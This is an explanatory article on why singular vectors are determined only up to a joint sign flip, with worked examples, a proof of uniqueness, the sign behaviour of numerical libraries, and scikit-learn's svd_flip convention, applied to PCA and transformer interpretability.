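# The sign ambiguity of singular vectors and the conventions for resolving it

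## What is a singular value decomposition, and what happens when signs are flipped?

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms, each made of two vectors of length one and a number that is zero or greater. Statisticians use it to summarise tables of data, and researchers who study neural networks use it to take apart the matrices that a network has learned. Reversing the direction of both vectors in a term leaves the term, and therefore the matrix, unchanged. Because of this sign ambiguity, both versions are equally valid, but a program that computes an SVD has to return one of them. Chemists, programmers and interpretability researchers have each adopted conventions for dealing with the ambiguity.

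### The sum of terms

In symbols, the SVD of a matrix W is

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The raised T turns a column into a row, so uvᵀ is a column times a row, which gives a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. The numbers σ are the singular values, conventionally listed in descending order. The vectors u, called left singular vectors, are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two are perpendicular. The vectors v, called right singular vectors, are also orthonormal. A u and a v with the same singular value form a singular pair.

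Every real matrix has such a decomposition. According to Martin and Porter's *The Extraordinary SVD*, Eugenio Beltrami and Camille Jordan discovered it independently more than a century ago, but it became widely used only in the 1970s, after numerical analysts had found practical ways to compute it. The number r of terms with a positive singular value is the rank of the matrix. The terms are ordered by singular value, largest first, and by the Eckart–Young theorem the sum of the first k terms is the best rank-k approximation to W. This is why people who want to know what a large matrix does usually begin with its first few singular pairs.

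What a term does becomes clear when the matrix multiplies a vector x:

Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·x)uᵣ

The dot product v₁·x is a number that measures how far x extends along v₁. The term multiplies that number by σ₁ and produces an output of that size along u₁. The explainer *Six and a half intuitions for SVD* therefore calls the v's input directions and the u's output directions. "Read vector" is a convenient name for a v, and "write vector" for a u.

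The dot product v·x is positive when x has a component along v and negative when x has a component along −v. The term's output points along u in the first case and along −u in the second. One term therefore maps two opposite kinds of input to opposite outputs, and the matrix is the same whichever kind we call "positive".

### A worked example

Let A be the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). Its two singular pairs are

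- σ₁ = 2√2, u₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (1, 1)/√2
- σ₂ = √2, u₂ = (0, 1), v₂ = (−1, 1)/√2

In the first term, u₁v₁ᵀ has the rows (1, 1)/√2 and (0, 0), and multiplying by 2√2 gives (2, 2) and (0, 0). The second term has the rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1), and the two terms add up to A.

For the input x = (3, 1), ordinary multiplication gives Ax = (8, −2). We can also compute Ax from the singular pairs. The component of x along v₁ is 4/√2 = 2√2, which σ₁ scales to 8, so the first term is (8, 0). The component along v₂ is −2/√2 = −√2, which σ₂ scales to −2, so the second term is (0, −2). The two terms again add up to (8, −2).

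If we reverse both vectors of the first pair (a joint flip), u₁ becomes (−1, 0) and v₁ becomes (−1, −1)/√2. The dot product of v₁ and x changes from 2√2 to −2√2, and the scaled value changes from 8 to −8. But u₁ has also reversed, so the output is −8 times (−1, 0), which is still (8, 0). A joint flip leaves the output unchanged for every input, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ. The second pair can be flipped independently of the first, so A has four equally good decompositions with these singular values.

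Reversing u₁ alone changes the sum. The first term then has the rows (−2, −2) and (0, 0), so the sum has the rows (−2, −2) and (−1, 1), which is not A because the first row has changed sign. The vectors u₁ and v₁ can be reversed together but not separately, because the equation Av₁ = σ₁u₁ determines u₁ once v₁ is chosen.

Even an expert can choose signs that don't match. In a 1999 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the mathematician Gilbert Strang decomposed a variant of A with rows (4, 4) and (−3, 3). He found the v's as eigenvectors of AᵀA and the u's as eigenvectors of AAᵀ. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches without turning it off its line, and it may point either way along that line. Strang picked (1, −1)/√2 for v₂ and (0, 1) for u₂. Each choice is valid by itself, but when he multiplied the factors back together, the bottom row came out as (3, −3) instead of (−3,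 3). He saw that something was wrong, couldn't find the mistake on the spot, and left it for the next class. MIT OpenCourseWare's later course notes, *Singular value decomposition*, correct the example by computing Av₂, which is −3√2 times (0, 1). Since a singular value can't be negative, the minus sign has to go into the vector, so u₂ is (0, −1).

### Why the direction matters to anyone

Flipping the signs of a left singular vector and its matching right singular vector together never changes the matrix, but it can matter when someone looks at one of those vectors by itself. A plot along that vector is mirrored, a list of words sorted by their scores along it is reversed, and two runs of the same analysis appear to contradict each other even though the data haven't changed. If one run returns v and another returns −v, the cosine between them, a standard measure of similarity, is −1 where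 the analyst expected 1, and their average is the zero vector.

In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) show sign flips that are visible in images. They started with 265 photographs of ten people, stored as one column of pixel values per photograph. They repeatedly drew 200 photographs at random and computed the first three left singular vectors. Displayed as an image, each vector looks like a blurred face, known in face recognition as an eigenface. Between draws, the second eigenface, and occasionally the third, turned into its photographic negative. Each draw contained somewhat different photographs, which would explain small differences, but light and dark swapped across the whole image, which is a sign flip. Signs can also flip when the data are identical, because one of MATLAB's two standard SVD routines has a random component.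 Bro and colleagues warn that its results may differ between runs on the same matrix.

Sometimes the person drawing a plot chooses the sign by preference. Martin and Porter describe an SVD of roll-call votes in the United States Congress, with a row for each legislator, a column for each bill, and entries of +1 for yea, −1 for nay and 0 for no vote. One of the two leading singular vectors separates the parties. In the plot of the 2001–2002 Senate, Democrats are on the left and Republicans on the right. A footnote explains that the SVD determines this vector only up to a sign, and that the analysts chose the sign to match the usual political convention. Other results from the same method do not depend on that choice. For the House of the same years, the first two terms of the sum were enough to tell correctly whether a vote passed or failed in 984 of 990 cases. Flipping both vectors of a pair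 together would not change this figure, because it is computed from whole terms rather than from one vector of a pair.

Most people meet the problem through principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions in which a set of data varies most. PCA is an SVD of centred data, meaning a matrix with one row per data point and one column per measured quantity, from which each column's mean has been subtracted. The vector v₁ is the direction of greatest variance, and σ₁² divided by the number of points is the variance along it. The entries of v₁ are often called loadings, and the entries of σ₁u₁, which are the positions of the data points along v₁, are their scores. Flipping u₁ and v₁ together negates the loadings and scores but does not change the variance. Because the data are centred, the scores on each component add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, there are points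 on both sides of zero, and a flip swaps the two sides of the plot.

The term "principal components" refers to the vectors v in *Six and a half intuitions for SVD* but to the scores in *Benchmarking large-scale single-cell RNA-seq analysis*.

### The parts of a transformer

The later uses of the SVD concern transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each by a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the network in terms of its residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for such studies, the vector has 768 entries. *The Communication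 Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) expresses it as the exact sum of the token's embedding, a vector for its position, and whatever each earlier component has written. Because these terms are added, a write along u and a write along −u have opposite effects on the stream.

Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. One kind, the attention head, moves information from one position to another. Its QK matrix (for "query" and "key") determines which tokens attend to which, and its OV matrix ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the image model CLIP, gives the example of a head that attends to an image patch showing an apple. The attention pattern routes information from that patch, and the OV matrix determines which information about the apple is passed on, such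 as its redness. Each of the two matrices is a product of two thin ones, so its rank is low. In GPT-2 small, both are 768 by 768 but have at most 64 positive singular values per head.

The read-and-write picture fits the OV matrix directly, since v and u are both directions in the residual stream. In the QK matrix, u and v both read, and nothing is written. The matrix takes two residual stream vectors, x from the attending position and y from a position it might attend to, and returns a score. Each term of its SVD contributes σ(u·x)(v·y) to that score. In *SVD-Attention* (2026), the u's form a basis for queries and the v's form a basis for keys. Flipping the signs of u and v together reverses both readings but leaves their product unchanged.

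The other kind of component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), also called the feedforward block. A first matrix reads from the stream and feeds a large set of neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, and a second matrix writes the results back. *Six and a half intuitions for SVD* notes that a neuron closely resembles a singular pair, because both have an input direction and an output direction. However, a singular pair has no nonlinear step in the middle, and the pairs of one matrix are at right angles to one another. The neurons in a block usually cannot all be at right angles, because there are about four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. The more recent *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* draws on this resemblance when it breaks MLP weights into "detector-effector units", in which one singular vector detects a pattern in the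 input and controls how strongly a coupled vector acts on the output.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The table lists the space each vector in a pair belongs to when the matrix multiplies a column vector.

| Matrix | Size in GPT-2 small | v is a direction in | u is a direction in |
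|---|---|---|---|
| OV | 768 × 768 | the stream (read) | the stream (write) |
| QK | 768 × 768 | the stream (key side) | the stream (query side) |
| MLP input | 3,072 × 768 | the stream | the neurons |
| MLP output | 768 × 3,072 | the neurons | the stream |
| Unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | the stream | the vocabulary |

Before a component reads the stream, a normalisation step recentres and rescales the vector. Wang and Gentile and colleagues both absorb the fixed part of this step into the weights before analysing them. They cannot absorb the division by a positive number that varies with the input, but this division changes only the size of a reading along v, never its sign.

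Researchers often interpret a direction in the stream by token projection, which means multiplying the vector by the unembedding or embedding matrix to see which tokens score highest. In a stream with two dimensions and four tokens, for example, the unembedding matrix might assign the vectors (0.9, 0.1) to "hot", (0.6, 0.3) to "warm", (0, 0.8) to "table" and (−0.8, 0.2) to "cold". The vector u₁ = (1, 0) from the example above then gives the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0 and −0.8, so "hot" scores highest. After a joint flip, every nonzero score changes sign and "cold" scores highest. Somebody who looks only at the top of the list would therefore label the same singular pair "heat" on one computer and "cold" on another that returns the opposite signs.

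### Which side is left

Whether the left or right singular vectors are the input directions depends on which side of the matrix the activations are on. If activations are column vectors, as in Wx, the right singular vectors are the input directions and the left ones are the output directions. Many programs and papers instead store activations as rows and compute xW. This W is the transpose of the first, and transposing turns each σuvᵀ into σvuᵀ, so the left and right singular vectors swap roles. Wang uses columns and notes that TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, uses rows. Ferrando and colleagues also use rows, as do Gentile and colleagues, who treat left singular vectors as a head's input directions and right ones as its output directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) also uses rows, and appends a constant entry to the input so that the matrix it decomposes includes the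 bias terms.

The mismatch can change what a list of tokens describes. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) decomposes the product of the output and value matrices, in that order, as USV and projects the rows of V onto the vocabulary to find the tokens that a head most encodes. In that order the product acts on column vectors, so under the paper's formula the rows of V are read vectors, and the tokens describe what the head responds to, not what it adds to the stream. A reader interpreting a published list of tokens needs to know both the left-or-right convention and the sign, which are separate questions.

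## Which signs are free, and which does the matrix fix?

For most singular pairs (u, v) of a real matrix, the only freedom is to flip the signs of both vectors together. If a singular value is positive and occurs only once, every SVD of the matrix contains either (u, v) or (−u, −v) for that value. There is more freedom when a singular value is zero, when two or more are equal, or when the matrix has complex entries.

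### The uniqueness theorem

Let W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ be an SVD with every σ positive, and let σₖ be different from all the other singular values. If another SVD of W has a pair (u, v) with the singular value σₖ, then (u, v) is either (uₖ, vₖ) or (−uₖ, −vₖ).

1. In any SVD, Wv = σu and Wᵀu = σv. Applying W and then Wᵀ to v therefore gives WᵀWv = σₖ²v.
2. Write v as c₁v₁ + … + cᵣvᵣ + w, where w is perpendicular to all the v's in the first decomposition. W sends w to zero, and WᵀW multiplies each vᵢ by σᵢ², so WᵀWv = c₁σ₁²v₁ + … + cᵣσᵣ²vᵣ.
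3. The two expressions for WᵀWv must agree, so cᵢ(σᵢ² − σₖ²) = 0 for every i, and σₖ²w = 0. Since no other singular value equals σₖ, every cᵢ except cₖ is zero. Since σₖ is positive, w is zero.
4. This leaves v = cₖvₖ. Both vectors have length one, so cₖ is 1 or −1.
5. Finally, u = Wv/σₖ = cₖWvₖ/σₖ = cₖuₖ, so u has the same sign change as v.

The other SVD cannot have different singular values, because their squares are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which depend only on W.

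Step 5 computes u from v, but v can also be computed from u. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), a theoretical study of transformers, finds the u's of an OV matrix first and then computes each v as Wᵀu/σ.

Each of the r pairs has two versions, and the choices are independent, so a matrix with r distinct positive singular values has 2ʳ decompositions. The matrix A from the worked example, with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1), has four:

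| Version | u₁ | v₁ | u₂ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | (1, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1)/√2 |
| First pair flipped | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1)/√2 |
| Second pair flipped | (1, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | (1, −1)/√2 |
| Both pairs flipped | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | (1, −1)/√2 |

Four vectors with two possible signs each can be combined in 16 ways. Four of these combinations reproduce A, and the other 12 give one or both rows the wrong sign. An attention head in GPT-2 small with 64 distinct positive singular values has 2⁶⁴ valid combinations, or about 18 quintillion.

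Someone who computes the u's and v's separately has to find the matching signs afterwards. Dey, Ofir and Grussler (2026) face this problem in *Inversion of the Multiplicative Matrix Compound Operator*, where they reconstruct a matrix from a table of the determinants of its square submatrices of a given size. Their algorithm recovers the left and right singular vectors separately, each only up to a sign. An extra step, which they call sign-consistency restoration, then adjusts the signs of the right vectors to match the left ones.

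### The relative sign

The matrix fixes the relative sign only because singular values cannot be negative. Without that rule, (−σ)(−u)vᵀ would be as good a term as σuvᵀ, and u could point either way for a given v. Engineers sometimes drop the rule. In *Impact of Estimation Errors of a Matrix of Transfer Functions*, Bakhit, Khattak and colleagues (2024) allow negative singular values so that the SVD of a matrix that varies with signal frequency can vary smoothly too. In one of their examples, a singular value follows the curve 2 sin Ω, where Ω is the frequency, so it passes through zero and becomes negative. Keeping it non-negative would mean using its absolute value, which has a kink at zero, and one of its two singular vectors would have to reverse direction there.

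In a symmetric matrix, the relative sign of paired left and right singular vectors matches the sign of the corresponding eigenvalue. For example, the matrix S with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) multiplies (1, 1)/√2 by 3 and (1, −1)/√2 by −1, so its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and its singular values are 3 and 1. If we choose v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, then Sv₂ = −v₂, and since σ₂ is 1, u₂ has to be −v₂. Zhang (2015), in *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond*, constructs the singular vectors of any symmetric matrix this way, using each eigenvector on both sides and multiplying one of the copies by the sign of its eigenvalue.

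We can reverse an eigenvector x by itself, because if Sx = λx, then S(−x) = λ(−x), and λ keeps its sign. Singular vectors come in pairs, and the two vectors in a pair, u and v, may belong to different spaces. When W isn't square, u and v have different numbers of entries, so we can't compare their directions, but the matrix still determines which of u and −u goes with v. When both vectors belong to the same space, as they do for an attention head's OV matrix, the sign of u·v also indicates whether the term writes along the direction it reads or against it.

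Zhang also gives a construction that turns a singular pair into a single eigenvector. It stacks v on top of u to make one long vector, and uses a symmetric matrix H that sends (v, u) to (Wᵀu, Wv). For a singular pair this is (σv, σu), so the long vector is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue σ. Flipping both u and v reverses the long vector, which is still an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Flipping u alone gives (v, −u), which is also an eigenvector of H, but with eigenvalue −σ.

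### Zero, complex and repeated values

When σ is zero, the equation Wv = σu becomes Wv = 0, which puts no condition on u. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) has singular values 2 and 0. For the zero value, u₂ and v₂ can each be (0, 1) or (0, −1), in any combination, so the matrix has eight decompositions instead of four. Zhang shows that if several singular values are zero, the corresponding v's can be any orthonormal basis of the space that W sends to zero. The corresponding u's can be any orthonormal basis of the space perpendicular to every output of W, and the two choices are independent.

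The sum of terms leaves out singular vectors whose singular value is zero, but a program that computes a full SVD returns them. In GPT-2 small, an OV matrix has 768 singular values, of which at most 64 are positive, so the matrix leaves at least 704 left vectors and 704 right vectors unpaired. Rounding errors usually turn the zeros into tiny positive numbers, which makes the 65th pair look genuine. But its u and v are unrelated, and the head cannot write to the direction u, so a list of tokens for u would be meaningless with either sign.

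For a complex matrix, the sign becomes a phase, a complex number e^(iθ) of absolute value one. The SVD then uses the conjugate transpose v* in place of vᵀ. If we multiply u and v by the same phase, the product is e^(iθ)u · e^(−iθ)v* = uv*, so the term doesn't change. Each pair therefore has a circle of versions instead of two, and the sign flip is the case θ = 180°.

If two singular values are equal, we can rotate their singular vectors without changing the matrix. Suppose (u₁, v₁) and (u₂, v₂) share the value σ, and let c and s be the cosine and sine of any angle. We replace u₁ by cu₁ + su₂ and u₂ by −su₁ + cu₂, and do the same to the v's. When we multiply out the two new terms, the mixed products u₁v₂ᵀ and u₂v₁ᵀ cancel, leaving σu₁v₁ᵀ + σu₂v₂ᵀ. We must apply the same rotation to the u's and the v's, just as we must flip both signs together.

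The rotation can change the relation between u and v. The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (3, 0) has eigenvalues 3 and −3, so its singular value 3 occurs twice. In one valid SVD, the first pair is u = v = (1, 1)/√2, with u·v = 1, and the second is v = (1, −1)/√2 and u = −v, with u·v = −1. Another valid SVD contains the pair v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), with u·v = 0. In *Singular Value Decomposition: A Geometric Rediscovery*, Paul Agron (2026) notes that the eigenvectors are more tightly constrained here than the singular vectors, because 3 and −3 are different eigenvalues.

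A single calculation produces the phases, the rotations and the signs. *Density-matrix renormalization group* (2023), an introduction to a method in quantum physics, gives it in an appendix. Let U and V be the matrices whose columns are the singular vectors, and Σ the diagonal matrix of singular values. For any unitary matrix Q (the complex counterpart of a rotation or reflection), QQ* is the identity, so we can insert it without changing anything:

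UΣV* = UΣQQ*V* = (UQ)Σ(VQ)*

The last step requires QΣ = ΣQ. The entry of QΣ − ΣQ in row i and column j is qᵢⱼ(σⱼ − σᵢ), so qᵢⱼ must be zero whenever σᵢ and σⱼ differ. If all the singular values are distinct, Q is diagonal and each pair of singular vectors gets its own phase. If k of them are equal, Q can mix those k pairs through a k × k block. For a real matrix, each block is a rotation or reflection, and a block of size one can only be 1 or −1, which is the sign ambiguity. Zhang proves that real matrices allow no other freedom among the pairs with positive singular values.

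### Nearly equal values

Exact ties between singular values are rare in measured or trained matrices. Bakhit and colleagues show that adding random Gaussian noise to a matrix makes its singular values distinct and non-zero with probability one. Ties do occur in matrices with a regular structure. In the theoretical model of *Generalization or Hallucination?*, two singular values of the OV matrix each occur n − 1 times, where 2n is the number of left singular vectors. An attention head's zero singular values also remain after training, because they come from the shape of its two thin factors.

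Near ties between singular values are common and cause almost as much trouble as exact ties. If a matrix has 768 singular values, they all lie between zero and σ₁, so the average gap between neighbours is at most 0.13% of σ₁. When two values are that close but distinct, the uniqueness theorem still applies, but a small change in the matrix can rotate their singular vectors by a large angle.

The diagonal matrix with entries 1.001 and 0.999 has (1, 0) as its first right singular vector. Noise that changes both off-diagonal zeros to 0.01 turns that vector by 42°, and noise that changes them to −0.01 turns it by 42° the other way. The first singular vectors of the two noisy matrices are then 84° apart, with a cosine of only 0.1. Reversing one of them changes the cosine to −0.1, so neither choice of sign brings them close. With diagonal entries of 2 and 1, the same noise turns the vector by only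 0.6°.

According to the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, calculations of how singular vectors respond to small changes in the matrix depend on 1/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²) for the closest two singular values. This factor is about 250 for the values 1.001 and 0.999, and one third for 2 and 1. Another page of the documentation also warns that these calculations become unstable when any two singular values are close together.

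The individual vectors can be unstable, but the plane that the two span stays stable as long as the other singular values are well separated from these two. For this reason, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, avoid basing their main results on individual vectors. They compare the weights of language models before and after further training. As a rough check, they match the old and new singular vectors by position in the list, align their signs and measure the angle between them. After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the angles are small. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, many matched vectors are nearly perpendicular even with their signs aligned. Such an angle could mean that the model has changed what it reads and writes, or that neighbouring vectors have mixed or swapped places.

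Zhu and colleagues base their main results on the whole space spanned by the leading singular vectors, and only where there is a gap between the last singular value they keep and the next one. In a model that went through two stages of reinforcement learning, they find that recombining directions within the old input and output spaces leaves a median of 87% of the weight change unexplained. Keeping the old singular values but letting both sets of vectors change leaves 1.8% unexplained. Neither figure depends on the signs of the vectors.

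### What a flip changes

Most quantities that a joint flip reverses have a close relative that it leaves alone.

| Reversed by a joint flip | Unchanged by a joint flip |
|---|---|
| The entries of u and of v | The entries of σuvᵀ |
| The score v·x of an input x | The component of x along v, which is (v·x)v |
| The cosine between v and some other vector | The absolute value of that cosine |
| The order of a ranked list of tokens | Which tokens are at opposite ends of the list |

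The matrices uuᵀ and vvᵀ are also unchanged. They are called projectors because multiplying x by vvᵀ gives the component of x along v. If W is square, u·v is unchanged too. For the first pair of A, it is 1/√2 in all four versions. Absolute cosines and projectors are useful for comparing singular vectors from different matrices, but they also discard the relative sign of u and v. We cannot tell whether the first row of A is (2, 2) or (−2, −2) from σ₁, u₁u₁ᵀ and v₁v₁ᵀ alone, but we can if we also know u₁v₁ᵀ.

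A claim about a singular vector can be tested by replacing (u, v) with (−u, −v) and checking whether the claim is still true. In the earlier four-token example, u₁ gave "hot" the highest score and "cold" the lowest. "This vector separates hot from cold" passes, but "this vector means hot" fails. "The term raises the score of 'hot' when v₁·x is positive" also fails, because after a flip the same inputs have a negative v₁·x. "The term raises the score of 'hot' when the input is (1, 1)" passes, because it identifies the input without using the sign of v₁. Rewording a failed claim in this way is often enough to fix it. If the vector's singular value is close to others, the claim should also remain true under a common rotation of the vectors involved, and far fewer claims do.

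PyTorch runs an automatic test of this kind for complex matrices when it computes derivatives. According to the code change *Implement forward AD for linalg.svd and improve svd_backward*, the library checks that the quantity a user wants to optimise depends only on the subspaces spanned by the singular pairs, and not on their joint phase. Derivatives can reveal a dependence on phase because phase varies continuously. A real sign can only be 1 or −1, so a user with a real matrix has to test for dependence by flipping the signs of both vectors in a pair and repeating the calculation.

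## What signs do numerical libraries return, and what does svd_flip do to them?

The signs that most SVD programs return are side effects of steps designed for speed and accuracy, so one correct program can return the singular pair (u, v) and another (−u, −v). Some data-analysis packages add a final step that picks one version by a fixed rule. In several of them, that step is copied from svd_flip, a short function in *sklearn/utils/extmath.py* (2026), which is part of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn.

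### Where the raw signs come from

NumPy, MATLAB and, when running on a CPU, PyTorch all use LAPACK, a library of linear-algebra routines. LAPACK first simplifies the matrix with Householder reflections, which are matrices that act like mirrors. It builds one that turns a column of numbers x into a column whose only nonzero entry, β, comes first. A reflection preserves length, so β must be either |x| or −|x|, where |x| is the length of x, and both choices are mathematically valid.

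LAPACK's *dlarfg.f*, the routine that builds these reflections, gives β the opposite sign to α, the first entry of x. This avoids a rounding problem when the routine later divides by α − β. Suppose x is (1, 0.0001), which has length 1.000000005. If β were positive, α − β would be −0.000000005. A computer that keeps about seven digits would store the length as exactly 1, so the difference would be zero and the routine couldn't divide by it. Numerical analysts call this loss of digits cancellation. With a negative β, α − β is about 2, and the division is safe.

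For x = (3, 4), the routine sets β = −5. The resulting reflection has rows (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and sends (3, 4) to (−5, 0). With β = 5, the rows would be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). LAPACK builds the singular vectors from such reflections, so choosing the sign of β to keep a division accurate can also affect which way the vectors point. Bro and colleagues describe the resulting signs as a by-product of numerical stability, no more meaningful than random ones.

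They also report that MATLAB, as of 2007, always returned all-negative first singular vectors for an all-positive matrix. One of their examples is a table of ten countries, with columns for liquor, wine and beer consumption, life expectancy, and heart disease rate. Every number in the table is positive, but MATLAB returned v₁ = (−0.008, −0.068, −0.321, −0.320, −0.889).

For an all-positive matrix W, the entries of v₁ must all have the same sign. The vector v₁ is the direction that W stretches most, and if its entries had mixed signs, making them all positive would give a vector that W stretches even more. The same argument applies to u₁. The Householder step may explain why MATLAB returned the all-negative version. The first column of the reflection is x/β, and if x is all positive, β is negative, so that column is all negative.

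MathWorks' *svd*, the current documentation of MATLAB's SVD function, includes an example in which this column is close to the final u₁. The matrix has the rows (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). Its first column has length 9.17, so the first column of the reflection is (−0.11, −0.33, −0.55, −0.76). MATLAB's u₁ is (−0.15, −0.35, −0.55, −0.74). Later steps account for the small differences, but they could also reverse the vector. For example, if a singular value comes out negative, the program has to make it positive and reverse u or v to compensate. The all-negative result therefore depends on the implementation, and users can't rely on it.

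In iterative methods, the sign also depends on the starting vector, which is often random and which the method improves repeatedly. The simplest such method, power iteration, keeps multiplying the vector by WᵀW, which stretches its component along v₁ more than any other. For the matrix A from the worked example, AᵀA has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). Starting from (1, 0), we get (5, 3), then (34, 30), and the direction approaches (1, 1)/√2. Starting from (0, −1), we get (−3, −5), then (−30, −34), and the direction approaches (−1, −1)/√2. The result is v₁ if the starting vector has a positive dot product with v₁, and −v₁ if the dot product is negative.

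Bro and colleagues compared two MATLAB commands on one small matrix. The svd command used a direct method from LAPACK, while svds used the iterative Lanczos method from ARPACK. The first left singular vector was (−0.22, −0.05, −0.69, −0.69) from svd and (0.22, 0.05, 0.69, 0.69) from svds. The second and third left vectors also had opposite signs, as did the matching right vectors. The fourth left vector, (0, 0, −0.71, 0.71), was the same in both. Since the last two rows of the matrix are identical, this vector has singular value zero, so its sign isn't tied to that of any right vector.

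The function randomized_svd in scikit-learn combines the two approaches. It draws a block of random vectors, multiplies them repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose, and uses the result to reduce the matrix to a much smaller one. LAPACK then computes the SVD of the small matrix. Different random numbers give a different small matrix, and possibly different signs. Before version 1.2, the function used the same random seed by default, so repeated calls drew the same numbers. It now draws new ones on each call unless the user sets a seed.

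### What the documentation promises

According to its documentation, NumPy uses the LAPACK routine gesdd and returns orthonormal singular vectors, with the singular values in descending order. The documentation does not specify the vectors' signs. SciPy also uses gesdd by default, but according to its documentation, MATLAB and Octave use a different LAPACK routine, gesvd.

PyTorch's current SVD function, *torch.linalg.svd*, uses gesdd on a CPU and gesvdj on a GPU, according to the documentation for *torch.svd*, an older function that the library plans to remove. Moving a program from a CPU to a GPU therefore changes the SVD algorithm even if the code stays the same. The *torch.linalg.svd* documentation warns that different hardware and software may compute different singular vectors.

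MathWorks similarly warns that singular vectors can differ between machines and between releases of MATLAB, and adds that matching columns of U and V can flip their signs. *Inconsistency in behavior of SVD*, a discussion on a MathWorks site, attributes such differences partly to MATLAB's use of libraries optimised for particular processors, which round slightly differently. The matrix in that discussion had four equal singular values, so its singular vectors differed by more than their signs.

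Zhong (2025) asked MATLAB's user forum, *How does the svd function determine or fix the phase of singular vectors?* Christine Tobler of MathWorks replied that MATLAB does not standardise the sign or phase. For complex matrices, LAPACK does apply some standardisation, but MathWorks leaves this undocumented because a faster method might later use a different convention. Tobler advised anyone who needs a convention to apply it to the output, and suggested making the entry of largest magnitude in each vector real and positive. She added that many applications don't need a convention.

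### Why arbitrary signs matter for gradients

Machine-learning programs often differentiate through an SVD to compute the gradient of a loss, a number that training should reduce, with respect to the matrix's entries. According to PyTorch's documentation, the loss must not depend on the sign of a singular pair, or on its phase if the matrix is complex.

If the library returns the first version of u₁, (1, 0), adding 0.03 to both entries of the bottom row of A raises the second entry of u₁ from 0 to about 0.02. If it returns the flipped version, (−1, 0), the same change lowers that entry to about −0.02. A training program that tries to increase the second entry of u₁ would therefore raise the bottom row on a computer that returns the first version and lower it on one that returns the flipped version. Both gradients are correct for the vectors returned, so nothing in the calculation looks wrong.

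Squaring the entry in the loss solves the problem, because the square is 0.0004 in both versions. More generally, a loss can safely depend on quantities that a joint flip leaves unchanged, such as σuvᵀ or the projector uuᵀ. PyTorch's automatic check for complex matrices would not catch this error in a real matrix.

According to the documentation, the returned vectors are also not a continuous function of the matrix, so a tiny change in an entry can flip a returned vector from u to −u. If a user requests the full SVD of a rectangular matrix, PyTorch ignores gradients for the extra, unpaired vectors.

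### What svd_flip does

svd_flip takes the arrays U, whose columns are the left singular vectors, and Vᵀ, whose rows are the right singular vectors. By default, it works as follows.

1. For each column of U, it finds the position of the entry with the largest absolute value.
2. It looks up the original entry at that position and records its sign, 1 or −1.
3. It multiplies the column of U by that sign.
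4. It multiplies the matching row of Vᵀ by the same sign.

After step 3, the entry of each u with the largest absolute value is positive. Step 4 preserves the relative sign of u and v, so the terms still sum to the original matrix.

Suppose a library returns the SVD of A with the first pair of singular vectors flipped. The columns of U are then (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rows of Vᵀ are (−1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Step 1 finds the largest absolute value in the first position of the first column and the second position of the second column. To get the signed entries, the code joins the columns into (−1, 0, 0, 1) and takes the first and fourth numbers, −1 and 1. It flips the first pair because its entry is negative and keeps the second because its entry is positive. The result is the SVD of A given first in the worked example. The code produces the same result from any of the other three versions.

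The rule depends only on the sign of the entry with the largest absolute value, so most entries can be negative after the flip. For example, svd_flip changes (2, 2, −3)/√17 to (−2, −2, 3)/√17 because the largest entry in absolute value is negative, even though the original vector has two positive entries and a positive sum.

The deciding entry, which has the largest absolute value, is never zero. A vector of length one with n entries must have an entry of at least 1/√n in absolute value, since otherwise its squared entries would add up to less than one. For a vector of length one in GPT-2 small's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.036. The rule can still fail if two entries of opposite sign tie for the largest absolute value.

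### Choosing by U or by V

By default (`u_based_decision=True`), svd_flip uses the columns of U to choose the signs. With `u_based_decision=False`, it uses the rows of Vᵀ instead. In both cases, it multiplies the left and right singular vectors in each pair by the same sign.

In PCA, the U-based setting makes each component's largest score in absolute value positive, and the V-based setting does the same for its largest loading.

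In scikit-learn 1.4.2, PCA (in *_pca.py*) used the U-based rule for all of its algorithms. *Version 1.5* (2024), the list of changes for the next major release, announced that PCA, its variant SparsePCA, and TruncatedSVD would now set signs from the components, the vectors v. The developers wanted every PCA algorithm, including a new one that never computes U, to give the same signs.

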